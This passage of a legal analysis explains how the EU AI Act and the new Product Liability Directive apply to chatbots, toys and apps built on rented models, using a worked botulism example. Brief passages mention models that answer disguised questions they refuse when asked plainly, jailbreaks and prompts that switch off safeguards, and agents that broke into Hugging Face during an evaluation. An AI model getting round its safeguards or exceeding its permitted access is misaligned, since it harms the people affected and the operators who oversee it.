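A talking toy is a regulated product, but its conversation is meant to entertain and would probably not count as a safety function. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, explains that a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property.

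### Terms that exclude high-risk uses

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it harder for a company that sells a general assistant to avoid the high-risk duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where the system's capabilities make them feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding a use in the terms of service would not help a provider whose examples or advertising promote it.

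A latent capability can therefore have legal consequences, but mainly when the seller's description is broad. An assistant sold for "any office task" could be high-risk because it can rank job applicants. A shop's help chat might rank them just as well but not be classified as high-risk, because everything the shop publishes describes shopping. The European Commission confirms in its chapter on the uses listed in Annex III that a system cannot be high-risk under that annex unless its intended purpose includes one of them. This gives companies a reason to describe their products narrowly, whether or not they also restrict what the products can do.

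EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* points out that the draft excludes general chatbots with sufficient safeguards against influencing elections, such as one that clearly replies that it cannot give voting advice. Lei and colleagues found that some models refuse a question when it is asked plainly but answer it when it is disguised, so regulators will have to decide how reliable such a refusal must be.

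Even the final guidelines will not bind courts. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

### When a new purpose makes a company the provider

The European Commission's *Article 25* shows the rule for companies that change someone else's system. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it:

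1. puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
2. substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk; or
3. changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. It owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Under the draft guidelines, however, the same statement might not keep a broadly marketed system out of the high-risk category.

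CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to use its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone at a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. The company might become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, calls the rule a potential "massive time bomb".

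The same could happen with a shop chatbot if a manager pasted in CVs and asked it to rank the applicants. The shop uses the chatbot professionally, and recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses. DLA Piper (2026) reasons that the user of a multi-purpose system decides what it is for, and so may take on the provider's duties by choosing a high-risk use. The shop could reply that the Act defines purpose by the provider's documents, and that using a help chat to rank applicants is misuse, which the Act defines separately. That reply is convincing if one manager does this once, but much weaker if the shop writes the practice into its hiring procedure. The Commission's separate guidelines on Article 25 were still in development in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

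A shopper who gets a shop's chatbot to write Python has no obligations under Article 25. The Act does not treat someone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity as a deployer, and writing code is not one of its listed high-risk uses. Even Dezendorf, who rebuilt Chipotle's chatbot as a coding tool, would not have created a high-risk system. The words "other third-party" might, however, cover a private person who turned a shop chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants and offered it to employers.

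A company that builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model from the start is the tool's provider, even though it has not changed the purpose of an existing system. Article 25 requires it to have a written agreement with the model's supplier about information and technical access. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A company that downloads an open-weight model could have difficulty getting this agreement, since the developer may not know that the company exists.

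### Companies that retrain a model

A product maker can also become the provider of a new general-purpose *model*, which brings duties such as the documentation required by Article 53. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the Act sets no threshold for this, so the Commission set one in its guidelines. A company crosses it when its modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

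By Robinson's figures, Cursor's own training for Composer 2 used about three times as much computing as the Kimi base model had needed, or nine times the threshold. If Composer 2 is still general enough to count as a general-purpose model, Cursor would have a model provider's duties in the EU for its changes. A business that only writes a system prompt does no training, so it cannot reach the threshold.

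Hacker and Holweg would add a second test of whether a modification introduces or increases a risk. This would cover cheap fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards. But a small company would find the result harder to predict than that of a fixed numerical threshold, and might need a lawyer to tell it whether it had become a provider.

### A ban on foreseeable outputs

The July amendments to the AI Act added a ban, starting on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to produce such images. It also covers any other system, whatever its stated purpose, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

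According to the European Union's explanation of the ban, those steps must account for foreseeable misuse, including ways around the safeguards that need no significant technical modification. If users can easily get a birthday-card app to undress a colleague in a photograph, the app may be illegal, and its maker cannot defend itself by saying that it advertised only birthday cards. The ban does not cover the underlying capability, so a provider may build a model that could make such images as long as adequate safeguards stop it from doing so.

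This is probably the clearest European rule on latent capabilities. It is feasible because it covers a specific kind of output that a maker can test for. A general duty to prevent every harmful answer would be much harder to define.

### Software and rented models as products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products. An app launched in 2025 may therefore stay under the old law unless a later update changes it so much that it counts as a new product. Under the old law, it was disputed whether software was a product.

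A directive binds governments, so an injured person relies on the national law that implements it. Member states have until 9 December to pass those laws. If a country misses the deadline, a victim could not normally enforce the directive directly against a private company, but the court would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allowed. A claimant therefore needs to check which law is in force locally.

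Article 4 settles whether software is a product by listing it as one. Its definition of a component also includes intangible items and "related services", which are digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. A model that an app reaches over the internet fits this definition, since the app could not answer without it. A model provider would therefore gain little in Europe from the American argument that it only sells a service.

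The directive's introductory text treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes, but it excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book. A defendant could therefore argue that a chatbot's bad advice is only information, like the newspaper column in *Krone-Verlag* (2021). In that case, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader hurt her skin. The EU's Court of Justice held under the old directive that the newspaper was not a defective product. A person harmed by a chatbot's advice could reply that the newspaper only printed a columnist's words, while the chatbot's software composed the answer itself. This reply seems stronger, because the software's purpose is to produce answers, but no court has yet applied the new directive to a chatbot.

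A component is within the "manufacturer's control" if the manufacturer integrates it, or authorises or consents to someone else integrating or supplying it. The same applies to updates. A manufacturer that rents a model and accepts the provider's updates is in control in this sense, even if it does not know what each update changes.

### The test for a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or less safe than the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, and several of those listed suit AI products:

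- how the maker presents the product, including its labels and instructions;
- its reasonably foreseeable use;
- the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale;
- the effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it;
- the needs of the people it is intended for.

The stated purpose is only part of this assessment. FoloToy could not have defended Kumma by leaving the age off the box, because a court would also consider who plays with teddy bears. The point about new features would have mattered for Tessa if the charity had offered it in the EU, because the chatbot became dangerous only after Cass upgraded it. It would also apply to a bear that stored a father's instruction to be less cautious.

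The directive's introductory text says that foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the predictable behaviour of children, and that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A notice like the one on Pak'nSave's recipe tool might therefore affect what customers could expect of a recipe, but it would be very unlikely to excuse a recipe for a drink that gives off poisonous gas.

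A product is not defective merely because a better one exists or appears later. The maker of an app built on an older model can rely on this rule when a more careful model comes out, but may still have to update the app if safety requires it.

### Who has to pay

Article 8 makes the product's manufacturer liable, and this includes a company that puts its own name on a product someone else made. A shop that presents a bought-in chatbot as its own may therefore count as the manufacturer. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective.

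If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and sometimes the company that stored and packed the goods. If nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. This would have helped a family harmed by the plush toy the BBC tested, because nobody could establish who made it.

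Under Article 11, a component maker escapes liability if it proves that the product's defect came from the product's design or from the product maker's instructions. A model provider would use this defence whenever a product maker wrote a system prompt that switched off the model's safeguards. The result resembles that of the American component rule, but in Europe the provider has to prove where the defect came from.

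Most manufacturers can also avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. They cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control. If a faulty update removed a chatbot's limits, as DPD said happened to its chatbot, the maker could not defend itself by arguing that the original version was safe.

Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A maker might argue that no tester could have found one bad reply among so many possible conversations. But a court could decide that the weakness was discoverable, even if the particular reply was not, because developers have known for years that models give false answers. Article 18 lets countries restrict this defence.

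### Modified products and free models

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then offers it on the market counts as a manufacturer. A modification is substantial if product safety law treats it as such. Where that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

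A person who jailbreaks a recipe app at home does not become a manufacturer, because they do not offer the changed app commercially, but a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model and sells the result might. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company which becomes a new provider under the AI Act should always become a new manufacturer under the directive too. One test for both laws would be simpler for companies, but the laws have different aims, and a small change could injure someone even if it used far less than a third of the original computing.

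The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. If a hobbyist publishes a model and a toymaker puts it in a teddy bear, a family harmed by the toy can sue only the toymaker. An AI company that releases open weights to attract paying customers would find it harder to claim this exemption.

### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Since the important evidence is usually on the companies' servers, Article 9 lets a court order a defendant to disclose it once the claimant has made a plausible case. For a chatbot, this could include the conversation logs, the system prompt and pre-launch test results. The court can limit disclosure to protect trade secrets.

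Article 10 then helps the claimant with several presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut. The court presumes that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. Where a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

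These rules may matter more for AI products than the definition of a defect, because few injured people could explain why a model gave a particular answer. Companies also worry most about these rules, since a maker that has deleted its logs may find it hard to rebut a presumption. A sensible maker will now record which model and prompt produced each answer, and that record may help outsiders more than any label on the product.

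### A cooking assistant and a 100,000-euro injury

Suppose a Spanish company launches a cooking assistant in 2027 that runs on a model rented from an American provider. A user asks how to preserve garlic in olive oil, and the assistant tells her to keep the jar in a cupboard for two months. She gets botulism, which garlic stored in oil at room temperature can cause, and spends weeks in hospital. Her treatment and care cost €35,000, she loses €45,000 in earnings, and a court values her pain and suffering at €20,000.

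She can sue the Spanish company as the maker of the product. If the model was a defective component that made the assistant defective, she can also sue the American provider and its EU importer or representative, if it has one. Her contract with the app does not matter, because Article 15 prevents companies from limiting their liability to an injured person. A guest who ate the oil could bring the same claim without having seen the app.

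She would need the conversation, her medical records and, ideally, a test of the jar. People are entitled to expect that a cooking assistant's advice will not give them botulism, so the defect should be easy to show. If the jar contains the toxin, the court can presume the causal link. Her claim against the model's provider is harder because she has to show that the fault lay in the model. Hacker and Holweg's test would help. If an unmodified copy of the model answers that the oil should be refrigerated and used within days, the fault is more likely to be in the Spanish company's prompt or recipe files.

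If both companies were at fault, Article 12 lets the claimant collect the full €100,000 from either. The one that pays can then claim a contribution from the other under national law and their contract. If a court puts 60% of the responsibility on the provider and 40% on the app maker, the provider could recover €40,000 if it paid the claimant, and the app maker could recover €60,000 if it did.

| Situation | She can collect from | App maker finally bears | Model provider finally bears |
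|---|---|---|---|
| Both at fault, no special contract terms | Either company | €40,000 | €60,000 |
| Both at fault, she sues the app maker, and the contract caps its claim on the provider at €5,000 | Either company | €95,000 | €5,000 |
| Both at fault, app maker bankrupt | In practice, the provider | €0 | €100,000 |
| Fault only in the app maker's prompt | App maker | €100,000 | €0 |

The cap in the second row cannot reduce what she receives, but it moves most of the loss to the app maker, the smaller company. If she sued the provider instead, the cap would not apply, and the provider could recover only the app maker's €40,000 share unless the contract also entitled it to an indemnity. So her choice of defendant could decide which company bears most of the loss.

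The directive lets a micro or small enterprise that makes a software component agree with the product maker that the maker will not seek repayment from it. A leading model provider is too large to use this rule, and national law determines whether it can obtain the same promise by contract.

Her own behaviour can also reduce the award. If the assistant had told her to refrigerate the jar and she had not done so, a court might cut the damages by 20%, to €80,000, or refuse damages altogether. Someone else's fault does not reduce the damages. If a friend had moved the jar from the fridge to the cupboard, the companies would still owe her the full amount if a defect had contributed to the injury.

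The claim is less certain if the same assistant recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller. The maker would argue that nobody is entitled to expect medical accuracy from a cooking app. She could answer that people are entitled to expect a cooking app not to give doses at all. She has a good case, because plain health questions are foreseeable and a filter could have blocked many of them. A user who spent an evening getting around the app's refusals has a weak case, because that misuse is much less reasonable and the court can reduce or refuse damages for the user's own fault.

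### Losses the directive does not cover

Article 6 of the directive limits compensation to death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. Injury includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, so a child could claim for an illness caused by a toy's conversations, but not for being upset by them. It excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property used exclusively for work.

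The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so Moffatt, who lost money because Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed a discount, would have no claim under it. The earnings lost by the woman with botulism are different because they result from an injury. Discrimination and breaches of privacy do not qualify by themselves either, so a job applicant whom a recruitment tool wrongly rejected would have to rely on another law.

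The directive treats data loss more generously than American product liability law usually does. If a clothing shop's chatbot wrote a program that erased a customer's family photographs, the customer might claim for the lost data. The customer would still have to show that the chatbot was defective, and a court might reduce the award because the customer ran the program without a backup. A freelancer who lost work files the same way would get nothing under the directive.

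Only individuals can claim for their own losses, so a company harmed by an AI product must rely on contract or ordinary negligence law. Claims must normally start within three years of the victim learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation usually expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

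### The dispute over a separate AI liability law

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022 to fill some of these gaps. The AI Liability Directive would have covered claims based on fault, including claims against companies that *use* AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

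On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring back the withdrawn AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that the manufacturer has to pay for the damage. She wants a law that also covers how AI is developed and tested. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules and that Europe needs less regulation.

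The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, names the centre-right member Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law. The Commission has sided with Kokalari. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous AI agents.

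Van Sparrentak's comparison is less persuasive for ordinary consumer products, because the new Product Liability Directive already treats software much like a phone charger. It is stronger for harm during testing. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the victim was a company, and the agents were part of an evaluation. The directive does not cover companies' losses or systems that have not been placed on the market or put into service. Regulators can fine a developer under the AI Act, but a fine does not compensate the victim. Kokalari's side can reply that victims can still sue under national negligence law and that companies have not yet had time to adapt to either new law.

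Reviving the 2022 proposal would do less for users of single-purpose products. Its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, and most shop chatbots and recipe apps are not high-risk. For other systems, a court could have presumed a causal link only if proving one would have been excessively difficult for the claimant, who would still have had to prove the company's fault. The proposal might have helped someone who lost money by following a chatbot's bad advice a little. The woman with botulism already has a better claim under the directive.
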